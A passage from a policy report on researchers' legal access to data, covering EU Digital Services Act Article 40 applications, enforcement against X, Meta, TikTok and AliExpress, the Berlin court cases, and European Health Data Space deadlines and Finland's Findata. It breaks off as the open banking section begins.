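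But early applicants had to guess what a strong application looked like, because the regulator had not yet explained the criteria in detail. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, published its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) in December, some weeks after the first applications had gone in. Its full guidance for applicants came later. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it on 20 February, the day after the TikTok rejection. If weak applications were the main cause of failure, the success rate should improve among those who filed after February. By September, the 80 working days had passed for many of these later applicants, and they had not succeeded either, although universities had had only a few months to learn a new procedure.

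#### The burden of proof

Better preparation can't solve every problem with the evidence. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on online propaganda, argues that researchers who haven't had access before may not know enough to specify the data they need, and so fail the necessity test. It proposes a minimum list of data that platforms would always have to make available. The platforms' data catalogues should help researchers specify their requests, but Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial.

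The need for funding adds to the burden. Pierri and colleagues describe a circle in which researchers need data to win a grant, and need a grant to pay for the months of work that an application for data takes. The Irish survey gives this some support. A fifth of the respondents had funding that was still in progress or that depended on getting the data, and another fifth had none. Lack of funding may also be one reason so few of the planned applications arrived, since a researcher without funding loses nothing by dropping a plan.

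#### Ireland and its staff

Ireland was responsible for most of the designated services in 2025, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe a long administrative queue there and authorities with limited resources. The Irish regulator had a dedicated team of academics by September 2025 but was still recruiting that winter. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) advertised for an assistant director for vetted researchers, with a closing date of 13 January 2026. By that date, the first applications had been pending for about 52 working days. The recruitment agency Cpl's version of the advertisement, *Assistant Director Vetted Researchers*, includes designing the process for handling applications among the duties. This suggests that the regulator was still building its procedure while the time limits were running, though it doesn't prove that the team was too small.

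Even so, a backlog alone is not a convincing explanation. If Ireland received the same share of the actual applications as of the planned ones, it had about 35 by 19 May, or little more than one a week. That is few for a national regulator, even if each file is long and complicated. Coordinators in other countries had no approvals either. Concentration in Ireland could become a much bigger problem if researchers file the hundreds of applications they had planned.

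Ireland asks applicants to go through their home coordinators, but this spreads the work only if those authorities are ready for it, and some are not. Slovenia's regulator, which had refused the English request in 2024, scheduled an event for 2 December 2026 to explain the rules and start building a network of interested researchers, according to Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*. It plans to write national guidelines in 2027.

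#### An untested law

Matheson, which advises companies subject to these rules, calls the process novel and challenging for everyone involved. The regulator has no earlier decisions or judgments to guide it. It has to decide whether a project contributes to the understanding of systemic risks, and weigh a company's concerns about confidentiality and security. It must also apply privacy and copyright law as well as the DSA, and then supervise the researchers for as long as they have access.

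The first approval is probably harder than those that follow. A coordinator that approves a project has to send an order to a large company, which can afford to challenge it in court, while researchers whom the Irish regulator rejects have only a weak right of review. A careful official who is unsure about an application therefore risks more by approving it than by refusing it or asking more questions. No public evidence shows that officials have reasoned this way, but it would explain why no applications were approved even though their number was too modest for workload to be the reason.

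If this explanation is right, the pace should pick up once a few orders have survived an objection or a lawsuit. More staff would shorten the review of each file but would not remove the legal uncertainty.

#### The platforms' part

The platforms had little direct influence on what happened to applications up to September. No project had been approved, so no company had received a reasoned request. No platform could therefore have missed an access date or been fined under the DSA for withholding data covered by such a request.

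The companies have given some indication of how they will respond when the orders come. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, their representatives were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Some companies alluded to legal action against researchers and campaign groups.

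## Getting public data, and compelling a platform that refuses

Researchers who need only public data can apply directly to a very large platform or search engine under Article 40(12) of the DSA, without going through a regulator. This right has applied since 2023, two years longer than the procedure for internal data. It covers data that is "publicly accessible" in the service's online interface, such as posts and the number of people who shared them. A study of how a rumour spreads may need millions of posts, which researchers have to collect through the platform's API or by scraping its pages.

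The conditions are lighter than for vetted researchers. Applicants don't have to belong to a research organisation, but they must still meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity. They may use the data only for research that contributes to the understanding of systemic risks in the EU.

The platform must give access "without undue delay", including to real-time data "where technically possible". The Act doesn't set a number of days or specify when the period begins, so a researcher who has heard nothing for six weeks can't point to a missed deadline. The company also judges the application, even though it may be the subject of the research.

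### Waiting times and refusals

The best evidence is about X and comes from the European Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the company. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision with redactions in January 2026, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines it. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. Later, it repeatedly left applicants without a reply for more than a month, while expecting them to answer its own questions within two weeks. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.

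In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. Most of the other counts are hidden in the published document. With ordinary rounding, a rate of 4.7% requires at least 43 applications, two of them successful, so the sample was not tiny. But *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives 4.7% as the share of requests that X accepts in general, which one month can't establish.

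There is less evidence about the other platforms. The Irish regulator surveyed only 27 researchers who had used a platform's own access programme, and a third of them had received nothing. None of these figures gives a typical waiting time.

The decision against X makes "undue delay" a little clearer. The Commission criticised silences of more than a month. It also reasoned that requiring researchers to ask permission before they scrape public pages may itself cause undue delay. However, a company that takes three weeks to answer still can't be sure whether it complies.

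### The penalties and who can impose them

Only the European Commission can fine a very large platform or search engine for breaching Article 40. National coordinators can pass on complaints, and researchers can supply evidence. The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

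The basis for periodic penalty payments is less clear. Article 76 caps them at 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year per day". Peers reads this as up to 5% of annual turnover for each day, but "average daily" could apply to both income and turnover. Article 52 of the Act, which covers penalties by national authorities, explicitly uses "average daily worldwide turnover".

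For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the daily penalty could reach €5 million on the second reading and €1.825 billion on Peers's. On Peers's reading, the company would owe more after two days than the maximum fine of €2.19 billion for the breach itself, so the lower figure is more plausible.

On either reading, a platform's delay in answering a researcher does not by itself trigger the daily penalty. The Commission can use the penalty to make a company obey a decision, keep a binding commitment, answer a formal demand for information or submit to an inspection. For most refused applicants, the Commission must therefore investigate and reach a decision before it can impose the penalty, and the DSA sets no deadline for either step.

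A company can end an investigation early by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding and the company avoids a fine. If the company later breaks them, the Commission can fine it for the breach without proving that the original practice was unlawful.

### The Commission's investigations

The table follows the Commission's cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, all of which have covered researchers' access to public data. The case that the Commission opened against Temu, another shopping platform, on 31 October 2024 also covers this access.

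| Platform | Case opened | Result on researcher access | Months since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | Fine on 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 |
| X | As above | Plan to comply accepted in mid-July 2026 | 31 |
| TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach on 24 October 2025 | 20 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments on 18 June 2025 | 15 |
| Meta | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach on 24 October 2025 | 18 |
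| Meta | As above | Unresolved on 30 November 2026 | 31 |

#### X

The Commission gave X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and, 17 months later, fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's paid "blue checkmark", which misled users about who was verified, and for its inadequate public record of advertisements. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the total was lower than expected and that the Commission did not base it on the revenues of Elon Musk's other businesses.

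X had read the conditions for access very narrowly. Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to collect posts about elections in several countries, to see how the same networks of fake accounts target European voters. As Marsh and Seiling explain, X would have rejected the researcher for living outside the EU. It would also have objected that the study looked at how people misuse X rather than how X works, and that some of the posts were not about Europe. The Commission rejected all three arguments. It also ruled that a platform may not turn researchers away because they are not affiliated with an institution, or restrict them by charging for access.

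The ruling on scraping may help more researchers than any of these points. X's terms of service prohibited scraping, and the Commission found that such a ban directly contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions can now scrape public pages without asking first. X may detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify to continue. Even a short block could ruin a study during an election campaign, but scraping is still much quicker than waiting months for an answer.

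The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes a period of 90 working days for X to fix the problems with researcher access. According to Marsh and Seiling, X only had to produce a plan of action by the end of that period, in mid-April 2026. The European Board for Digital Services then has a month after receiving such a plan to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide.

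The Board gave its opinion on 15 June, two months after the plan was due. It isn't clear who took the extra month. The Board found the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of how X proposed to have its changes audited. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

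X promised to screen applications faster, provide the data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission's announcement does not give a number of days for the faster screening. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes. That deadline is 13 months after the fine and 37 months after the case began. An outside audit will follow. X would risk periodic penalty payments only if it failed to carry out the plan.

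It is too early to tell whether access has improved, because X is still within its six months. The fine alone did not persuade the company to stop resisting. In February 2026, more than ten weeks after the decision, X was still fighting in a Berlin court to withhold public data from researchers.

X also wants the EU's courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). A lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless the judges order it. Peers recounts that Amazon won such an order in a different DSA case, which delayed its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the order on appeal.

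#### AliExpress

The AliExpress case produced the quickest result. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the investigation covered several subjects, including researcher access, and that the company's commitments of June 2025 dealt with most of them. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, listed researcher access among the concerns the commitments were meant to remedy.

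Even so, 15 months is a long time to wait for a promise, and researchers have less reason to study a shopping site than a social network in an election year. The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026), so the fine isn't evidence either way about how the company treats researchers.

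#### Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025, the Commission announced that Meta and TikTok appeared to have breached Article 40(12) as well (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). Part of the complaint was that the platforms' procedures and tools hindered researchers and left them with partial or unreliable data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A time limit that ends when the platform grants access would not address the quality of the data.

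A preliminary finding does not oblige a company to change anything. Thirteen months later, Meta settled another part of the same findings, about how users report illegal content and appeal against the removal of their posts. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Meta now has four months to simplify both processes. The settlement does not cover researchers' access, and the findings on that remain unresolved (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). TikTok settled a case about advertising transparency in December 2025, but the finding on its treatment of researchers also appears to be open.

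Stanciuc observes that the Commission increasingly prefers commitments to fines. This could suit researchers who need data soon, since the Commission took nine months less to bind AliExpress to commitments than to fine X, counting from the opening of each case. But a settlement does little to clarify what the law requires of other companies. The decision against X resolved arguments about affiliation, location and scraping that any platform might have raised, and researchers can quote it when they apply to other platforms.

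### Suing for access in Berlin

A researcher who can't wait for the Commission can go to court. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections and online debate, has sued X twice, both times with support from the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings test cases. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who describe the cases in detail, work for these two organisations, which were on the winning side.

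Both times, DRI asked for an interim order, which a court can grant quickly if the case can't wait for a full trial. In the first case, which concerned elections in Germany, the Berlin regional court ordered X to give access in February 2025, shortly before the federal election. After X objected, the court reversed its order because DRI had waited too long before suing. German courts usually expect an applicant for an interim order to act within one or two months of learning of the problem.

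This rule works badly with a law that sets no deadline in days. If researchers sue after three weeks, the platform can reply that the delay is not yet undue, but if they wait three months, the court may conclude that the matter was never urgent. To address this, DRI set X strict dates for answering when it applied for data on the Hungarian election of April 2026, and it went to court as soon as X refused.

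DRI lost again at first, when a different judge at the regional court decided that German courts had no jurisdiction. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin overturned that decision and ordered X to give DRI access to its public data through the API until 30 June, with no limit on quantity. German law allows no further ordinary appeal in interim proceedings, so this ended the dispute over the order.

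#### What the court decided

The first question was where researchers could sue. EU rules normally require claimants to sue in the country where the company is based, which for X is Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and a claimant who loses may face a large bill. The Berlin court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, a civil wrong for which claimants can sue outside the company's home country, so DRI could bring its case in Berlin.

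The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. X argued that only individuals can be researchers under the Act, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political objectives. The court rejected both objections. It considered DRI's request proportionate because it covered only public data from 1 January to 30 June 2026, about three months on either side of the vote.

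Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, even in Germany, though they often do. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against the largest platforms. A judge in another country could still require researchers to sue in Ireland.

#### Whether the data came in time

The order came 54 days before Hungary voted on 12 April, so DRI could have had the data for the last weeks of the campaign. Because the request reached back to 1 January, DRI could also have collected earlier posts, though probably not those that users had since deleted. But Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, writing on 6 March, 17 days after the ruling, did not report having received any data.

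In the German case, the election took place while the two sides were still arguing. The two cases suggest that a court can act in time for an election if the researchers prepare for a lawsuit when they apply and have lawyers ready. Few university teams can do that, and a court order helps only the group that sued. The Commission's decision against X took almost two years, but the changes it requires should help every eligible researcher.

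### Objections from the platforms and the US government

#### Privacy and misuse

The platforms have reasonable privacy concerns. People who post in public may not expect a stranger to collect everything they have written over several years, and the collection can reveal their religion or politics. Researchers have also misused data before. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began when an academic gathered information on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app and passed it to a political consultancy. When the Commission announced its findings in October 2025, TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR.

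Article 40(12) requires researchers, including those who scrape, to show that they can protect the data. The Cambridge Analytica data included information that was not public, so that case better supports strict vetting of access to internal data than refusing access to public posts.

X's own conduct weakens its case further. Marsh and Seiling report that the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a product it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. A company that sells data on those terms can't easily argue that the same data are too sensitive for a non-profit group with a security plan. X also turned down researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds, but the Commission replied that X itself has to make sure any transfer abroad complies with the GDPR. In Berlin, X called DRI's data protection measures inadequate without saying why.

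Security is a harder question because a platform can't always tell a researcher's scraper from one run by a spammer or a hostile government. The Commission lets X block a suspicious scraper but requires it to readmit a researcher who proves eligible. This will work only if X responds quickly, which it has often failed to do.

X's lawyers also argued in Berlin that DRI's research was a way of interfering in elections. The Act requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, but it does not exclude them for their political views. Readers may still reasonably consider a group's political aims when they judge its findings.

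#### Censorship and American companies

The US government's objections go beyond data access. On the day of the fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on all American technology platforms and on the American people. In January 2026, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee obtained the Commission's decision by subpoena and published it, calling it the EU's "secret censorship decision". A long report and a hearing on the same theme followed.

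For researcher access, the charge of censorship is weak. This part of the decision requires X to let people study posts that are already public, and it doesn't require X to remove any. The committee also described the data as coveted back-end data, but X sold the same data to its customers. A more careful objection is that the DSA also obliges the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and civic debate, and a study that finds such a risk could lead regulators to press for changes in moderation. Someone who considers those duties a threat to free speech has a reason to dislike the research that supports them. But researchers could also use the data to show that a platform is suppressing lawful speech, or that officials have exaggerated a threat.

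The Commission has not singled out American companies either. Nearly half of the companies it has designated are from other countries, according to Peers, and the Chinese company AliExpress was fined more than four times as much as X.

The dispute has put individual researchers at risk. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including some associated with DRI, and that the United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. Many respondents to the Irish survey already feared such repercussions in spring 2025, before any of this happened, and some may now decide not to apply.

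## Obtaining health data for research

The EU has set a deadline in law for handing over health data, whereas under the DSA a regulator decides case by case how long a platform may take to hand over internal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, through which researchers will be able to obtain hospital records, disease registers and similar data from any member state. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists the stages in which the regulation applies, and the stage researchers need begins on 26 March 2029.

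Researchers will deal mainly with a health data access body, the national authority that grants permits. It approves the project, collects the data from the holder (such as a hospital or register) and then gives the researchers access.

Suppose a team at Ghent University needs the records of 40,000 patients from a Belgian hospital group to study whether a diabetes drug lowers the risk of dementia.

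### From application to permit

Any person or company may apply, with or without a link to a research organisation. The access body checks that the regulation permits the purpose, that the project needs the data, and that the applicants have suitable expertise and safeguards. The Ghent team wants pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, so it must explain why anonymised data would not be enough. This is easy because the researchers have to follow each patient from prescription to diagnosis.

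The access body must issue or refuse a permit within three months of receiving a complete application. It can extend this by three months, for reasons that include the number of applications waiting. An understaffed body can therefore lawfully double its time limit, but unlike a coordinator under the DSA, it can't keep extending it.

The time limit starts only once the application is complete, and the regulation doesn't say how quickly the body must check whether anything is missing. *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that authorities set themselves a target for this check, for instance five to ten working days. Staff of Finland's permit authority led the work on the guideline for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the new rules. Applicants have four weeks to supply anything missing,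 or they get no permit.

The guideline also allows the access body to ask questions later, as often as necessary, and pauses the three-month limit each time until the applicant answers. Article 68, which sets the limit, does not provide for these pauses. An applicant could dispute them, but few will want to challenge the authority judging their project.

Before issuing the permit, the body must tell the team what access will cost. Fees must be proportionate to the cost of the work. They can cover the assessment, the preparation of the data and the hospital's expenses, and countries may charge university researchers less. A team that finds the estimate too high can ask for fewer datasets, or withdraw and pay only for the work already done.

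The hospital has to estimate its share of the costs, but the regulation sets no deadline for the estimate. The guideline suspends the authority's three-month deadline only for questions to the applicant, so the three months keep running while the authority waits for the hospital. A slow hospital can therefore use up the authority's time before the hospital's own deadline begins.

The permit lists the datasets, the purpose and the people who may see the data. It lasts as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more. Juuti and colleagues treat a change of staff as an amendment to the permit, whereas the DSA seems to require a new application.

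If the team also wants Danish and Spanish records, it still files only one application, which goes automatically to the access bodies in all three countries. Each body makes its own decision, though it may choose to recognise another's permit.

The deadlines differ for two groups of applicants. Public health authorities get a decision within two months, though the body can extend this by one month. Applicants who need only statistics can submit a simpler "health data request", which the body must assess within three months and, where possible, answer within another three.

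### From permit to data

Under the guideline, the Ghent team has 28 days to accept the permit before it lapses. The access body must then immediately request the data from the hospital. The hospital has to deliver the data within a reasonable time, and at most three months after the request. The body can extend this limit by up to three months in justified cases. Once the data arrive, the body has two months to check them, replace names with codes and open access. It can extend this two-month period, and the regulation sets no maximum.

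The table follows an application filed on 2 May 2029. It assumes that the access body needs two weeks to notice a missing document and that everyone then uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Who must act | Time limit | Date without extensions | Date with both three-month extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Access body | None | 16 May 2029 | 16 May 2029 |
| Supply the missing document | Researchers | Four weeks | 13 June 2029 | 13 June 2029 |
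| Decide on the permit | Access body | Three months, plus up to three | 13 September 2029 | 13 December 2029 |
| Accept the permit | Researchers | 28 days (guideline only) | 11 October 2029 | 10 January 2030 |
| Deliver the data to the access body | Hospital | Three months, plus up to three | 11 January 2030 | 10 July 2030 |
| Make the data available | Access body | Two months, or longer if it says so | 11 March 2030 | 10 September 2030 |

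The limits on the authority and the hospital add up to eight months, or 14 with both extensions. Checking, correcting and accepting take another ten weeks, so on these assumptions the team waits a little over ten months without the extensions and a little over 16 with them. The wait would be longer if questions suspended the count or if the last step took longer.

### Working in a secure processing environment

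An access body may give researchers access to data under a permit only in a secure processing environment, so they never receive their own copy of the records. In their application, the researchers have to list the software and computing power they need and describe any data of their own they want to bring in.

As under the DSA, each researcher has a personal login and the system records access. Researchers can see only the data their permit covers. The body must keep the access records for at least a year and arrange regular audits, some by outside firms. The European Commission must set the detailed technical and security requirements by 26 March 2027. It may also run an environment itself for projects that combine data from several countries.

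Researchers can take results out of the environment, but not personal data. The Ghent team could take out dementia rates by age and treatment, for example, after the access body has checked that they don't identify anyone. The regulation sets no time limit for this check. A team that has to redo its analysis for a journal might wait for several checks, long after the last deadline in the table has passed.

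Researchers who extract personal data or try to identify patients risk a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The body can also revoke their permit and bar them from the system for up to five years. It deletes the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. It may keep the formula that produced the dataset so that others can repeat the study. Researchers must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work in the environment.

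This arrangement makes a mistaken approval less dangerous, because the authority can later close the researchers' accounts. The DSA allows a platform to send a copy of the data to a university, and that copy is much harder to get back.

### The route through trusted data holders

A member state may designate a hospital or register as a trusted data holder if it has its own secure environment and the expertise to assess applications. When a project needs data only from that holder, the access body can forward the application to it. The holder then has two months to assess the project and propose a decision. The access body has another two months to decide and is not bound by the proposal.

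A decision under this simplified procedure can take four months, in two periods of two months each, compared with the ordinary three. It is quicker only than an extended decision, because Article 72 mentions no extension of either period. Researchers are more likely to gain time after the permit is issued, since the trusted holder prepares the data and opens access itself. But it isn't clear which deadline applies at that stage, because the last two-month period starts when the access body receives the data, and on this route it may never receive them.

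The Commission had originally wanted to let a single data holder issue permits itself. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2023), a collection of comments from national delegations, Austria objected that a data holder is not an authority and could be almost anyone in the health sector, so nobody would be controlling misuse. Under the final text, the holder advises a public authority, which makes the decision. That probably takes longer, but a hospital could have reasons to refuse a study that might embarrass it if it made the decision itself.

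### When a data holder is late

The access body can impose a daily penalty on a holder that misses its deadline, even without proof of bad intent, or that withholds data with the manifest intention of obstructing their use. Before imposing the penalty, it must notify the holder and allow it up to four weeks to respond.

This threat is more direct than the one in the DSA, under which the European Commission usually has to investigate and reach a decision before it can impose daily penalties on a platform. In the health data space, the deadline is known in advance, and the authority that requested the data can act as soon as it passes.

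The daily penalty a hospital would pay for supplying data late is not yet known. The regulation requires the amount to be transparent and proportionate, and each access body sets it under national law. The Commission has until 26 March 2032, three years after the research rules begin to apply, to issue guidelines on penalties.

A holder that breaches its duty to make data available also risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The maximum doubles if the holder ignores the measures the access body takes against it.

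These sums may have little effect on public hospitals. Each country can decide whether and how far its authorities may fine public bodies. This option covers the large fines but not the access body's own enforcement powers, so a daily penalty may still be possible. An authority reluctant to take money from a hospital could also extend the deadline if it can justify doing so.

Under Article 63, the access body can also bar a holder that repeatedly breaches the rules from applying for other holders' data for up to five years, while the holder must continue to supply its own. That could worry a university hospital or a drug company that depends on such data for its research, but a clinic that does no research would lose nothing.

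### Why silence does not count as approval

None of these penalties applies to an access body that misses its own deadline. The Commission's 2022 proposal, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 46, Data permit* (2022), included a remedy for this. It gave the body two months to decide, plus two more for complex requests. If the body still hadn't decided, "the data permit shall be issued". This amounted to deemed approval, or something close to it. The body could no longer have refused, but it would still have had to write a permit naming the researchers and datasets.

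BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, called this unacceptable. Its *Position paper on the proposed European Health Data Space* (2022) argued that an authority might miss its deadline because it had too few staff or too many requests, and that patients should not lose their protection for that reason.

The periods also changed during the negotiations. In January 2023, a compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2023), raised the limits for both the access body and the data holder from two months to three, with extensions of the same length. The European Parliament (2023) kept the two months but removed the sentence on late decisions. It also started the period only once the application was complete and gave applicants four weeks to fill any gaps. The final text combines the Council's longer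 periods with Parliament's starting point and four-week rule, and it does not treat a late decision as approval.

Parliament's amendment gives no reason for the deletion. BEUC's objection is a plausible reason. The final law also met two of BEUC's other demands, by ending the holders' power to issue permits and giving patients a right to opt out, but this doesn't prove that BEUC influenced lawmakers.

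Lawmakers had good reason to drop the rule, since automatic approval carries the same risk for medical records as for platform data. The rule might not have helped applicants much either, because an authority short of time could have refused the weaker applications on the last day.

But lawmakers put no other remedy in its place. If the access body needs more time, it must say so and give reasons. If it then misses the extended limit, applicants have to rely on national administrative law. Juuti and colleagues describe appeals against final decisions, which don't help applicants who are still waiting for a decision.

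The regulation relies more on publicity. Access bodies must publish every application soon after it arrives, and every permit and refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days of the decision. Outsiders will therefore be able to work out how long decisions take, which they can't do for the DSA. Rejections of incomplete applications may be missing, since the guideline lets each country choose whether to publish them.

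Every two years, each country must also report the average number of days between application and access. This average should include the early checks and pauses that the legal time limit excludes. The first figures may not appear until the second half of 2031.

### What happened in Finland

In 2019, Finland became the first European country to pass a specific law on the secondary use of health and social data, according to TEHDAS's *Country visit* (2023). "Secondary use" means any use beyond the patient's own care, such as research. A permit authority called Findata has handled applications since 2020.

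Researchers don't need Findata for every study, because a university hospital can still grant permits for its own records. They must apply to Findata for data from sources such as private clinics and Kanta, the national system of patient records, according to the University of Eastern Finland's guidance for staff, *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. Findata also decides on permits for projects that combine registers from several organisations.

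Findata received 411 applications in its first year and made 265 decisions, giving priority to requests about Covid. The other 146 applications, except any that applicants withdrew, were still waiting at the end of the year. At the same pace, clearing all 146 would have taken more than six months.

By 2024 the queue was getting shorter. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), by a company that regularly applies for Finnish data, passes on figures from the authority's annual review:

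| | First year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 411 | 316 |
| Decisions made | 265 | 340 |
| Decisions minus applications | −146 | +24 |

The fastest decision in 2024 took ten days, and half took 82 days or less. An authority working at this speed would decide most ordinary applications within the three months that the EU regulation allows. The 82 days cover only the decision, after which researchers still have to wait for the data.

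The 82-day median may also understate the typical wait for a new project. Of the 340 decisions, only 114 were new permits, while 183 were amendments to existing permits, which are probably quicker.

The large share of amendments also makes the improvement harder to explain. Findata received 23% fewer applications than in its first year and made 28% more decisions. Some of the additional decisions were probably updates to existing permits, which a new authority would not yet have had to make. The fall in applications may therefore have shortened the queue as much as faster work did.

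A complicated procedure can also shorten a queue by discouraging people from applying, so fewer applications aren't necessarily a good sign. Several groups of users complained that the Finnish law was unclear and difficult to apply. Parliament has since voted for a reform, which the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* attributes to these complaints. The reform changes the rules on applications, permits and costs, among other things.

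Unlike the DSA's coordinators in their first year, Findata approved projects. Besides the new permits and the amendments, it made 22 decisions on requests for statistics, which leaves 21 of the 340 decisions unaccounted for. Even if all 21 were refusals, they would be only 6% of the total.

Statistics Finland, another Finnish authority, tells applicants how long its queue is. On 11 May 2026, its *Application processing queue* (2026) showed 31 applications in processing and six in a preliminary check. Requests to add a colleague to an existing licence waited about four weeks before anyone started on them. A current figure like this is more useful to a researcher planning a project than a legal maximum, and publishing it takes the authority very little effort.

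### The concerns of patients and data holders

Patients' groups worry that authorities will rush their reviews of data requests. The European Patients' Forum, an umbrella organisation with 82 members, warns in *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) that ambitious deadlines, and calls to shorten them further, could put countries with thorough ethical and scientific reviews in a difficult position. Its Czech member shares this concern. Its French member, which has representatives on the committee that examines requests for national health data, responds to calls for faster access by saying that independent review already takes place "within reasonable timeframes".

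The warning would have been more convincing about the 2022 proposal, under which a slow ethics committee could have led to automatic approval. The final law requires the access body to refuse any application that doesn't meet the conditions, and lets it extend the three-month limit if it needs more time. For the ambitious deadlines, the Forum cites only the rule that decisions must be published within 30 working days, which doesn't shorten the assessment.

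The Forum is more convincing when it warns that smaller countries may lack the staff to deal with the steep rise it expects in the number and complexity of applications. The regulation doesn't define "public interest", one of the grounds for access, so each authority will have to decide what it covers. The Forum wants a common definition, and paid patient representatives on permanent advisory boards within the access bodies. Advisers could slow the first decisions, but might save time later if they help settle which kinds of project are acceptable.

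Patients can opt out of research on their records at any time without giving a reason. An opt-out doesn't affect permits the body has already issued. If one of the Ghent team's 40,000 patients opts out the day after the permit is issued, the hospital may still deliver that patient's record months later. Countries may also let public health bodies, and those working for them, use the data of people who have opted out, under strict conditions.

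Data holders complain mainly about the extra work. Klaus Reinhardt, the president of the German Medical Association, said that medical practices already suffer from too much bureaucracy and that somebody must compensate them for the cost of the change. He wanted Germany to exempt them from supplying data for research. The drug industry association BPI answered that such an exemption could leave researchers with incomplete data, as reported in heise online's *Pharma group critiques patient rights in Euro Health Data Space*. Under the regulation, the fees that researchers pay can include compensation for preparing the data, but they may not cover a practice's general costs of adapting to the new system.

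Companies also worry that a rival could apply for their data. The guideline advises access bodies to ask the company holding the data whether an applicant is a direct competitor and which parts of the data contain trade secrets. The body can attach conditions to the permit or leave some data out, and it must refuse if neither is enough. It has to decide within the same three months, even though the company doesn't have to take part in the assessment.

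Some countries may not be ready by 2029. Countries have to tell the Commission by 26 March 2027 which authorities will act as access bodies. In June 2026, the Czech patients' organisation reported that the country had postponed the detailed rules on secondary use until the EU provides more guidance.

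## Obtaining financial data held by banks

In the EU and the UK, bank customers can have their account data sent to another firm, such as a budgeting app or a lender. This is usually called open banking, which the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) describes as a relationship among consumers, financial companies and authorised third parties. The recipient is normally a business acting for a customer, although researchers could ask volunteers to share their data through such a business.

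A researcher with a health data permit waits for one dataset, but a budgeting app needs new transactions every day for as long as the customer uses it, so the bank has to keep a connection running. If the bank opened the connection on time but it failed every weekend, the bank would have met its deadline and the app would still be unreliable. Laws on access to bank data therefore need both a deadline for opening the connection and a standard for how well it works afterwards.

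Banks had reason to resist, since many of the firms asking for data wanted to compete with them. Their record is good evidence on whether a law can make reluctant companies build a channel for outsiders and keep it open, but poor evidence on whether companies would open themselves to an auditor. A budgeting app reads transactions that the customer can already see and doesn't investigate whether the bank treats its customers fairly. The customer's consent also determines who may have the data, whereas under the DSA a regulator decides. An auditor wants the company's own records, some of them embarrassing, and no customer can consent to their release on the company's behalf.

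### How the connection works under EU payments law

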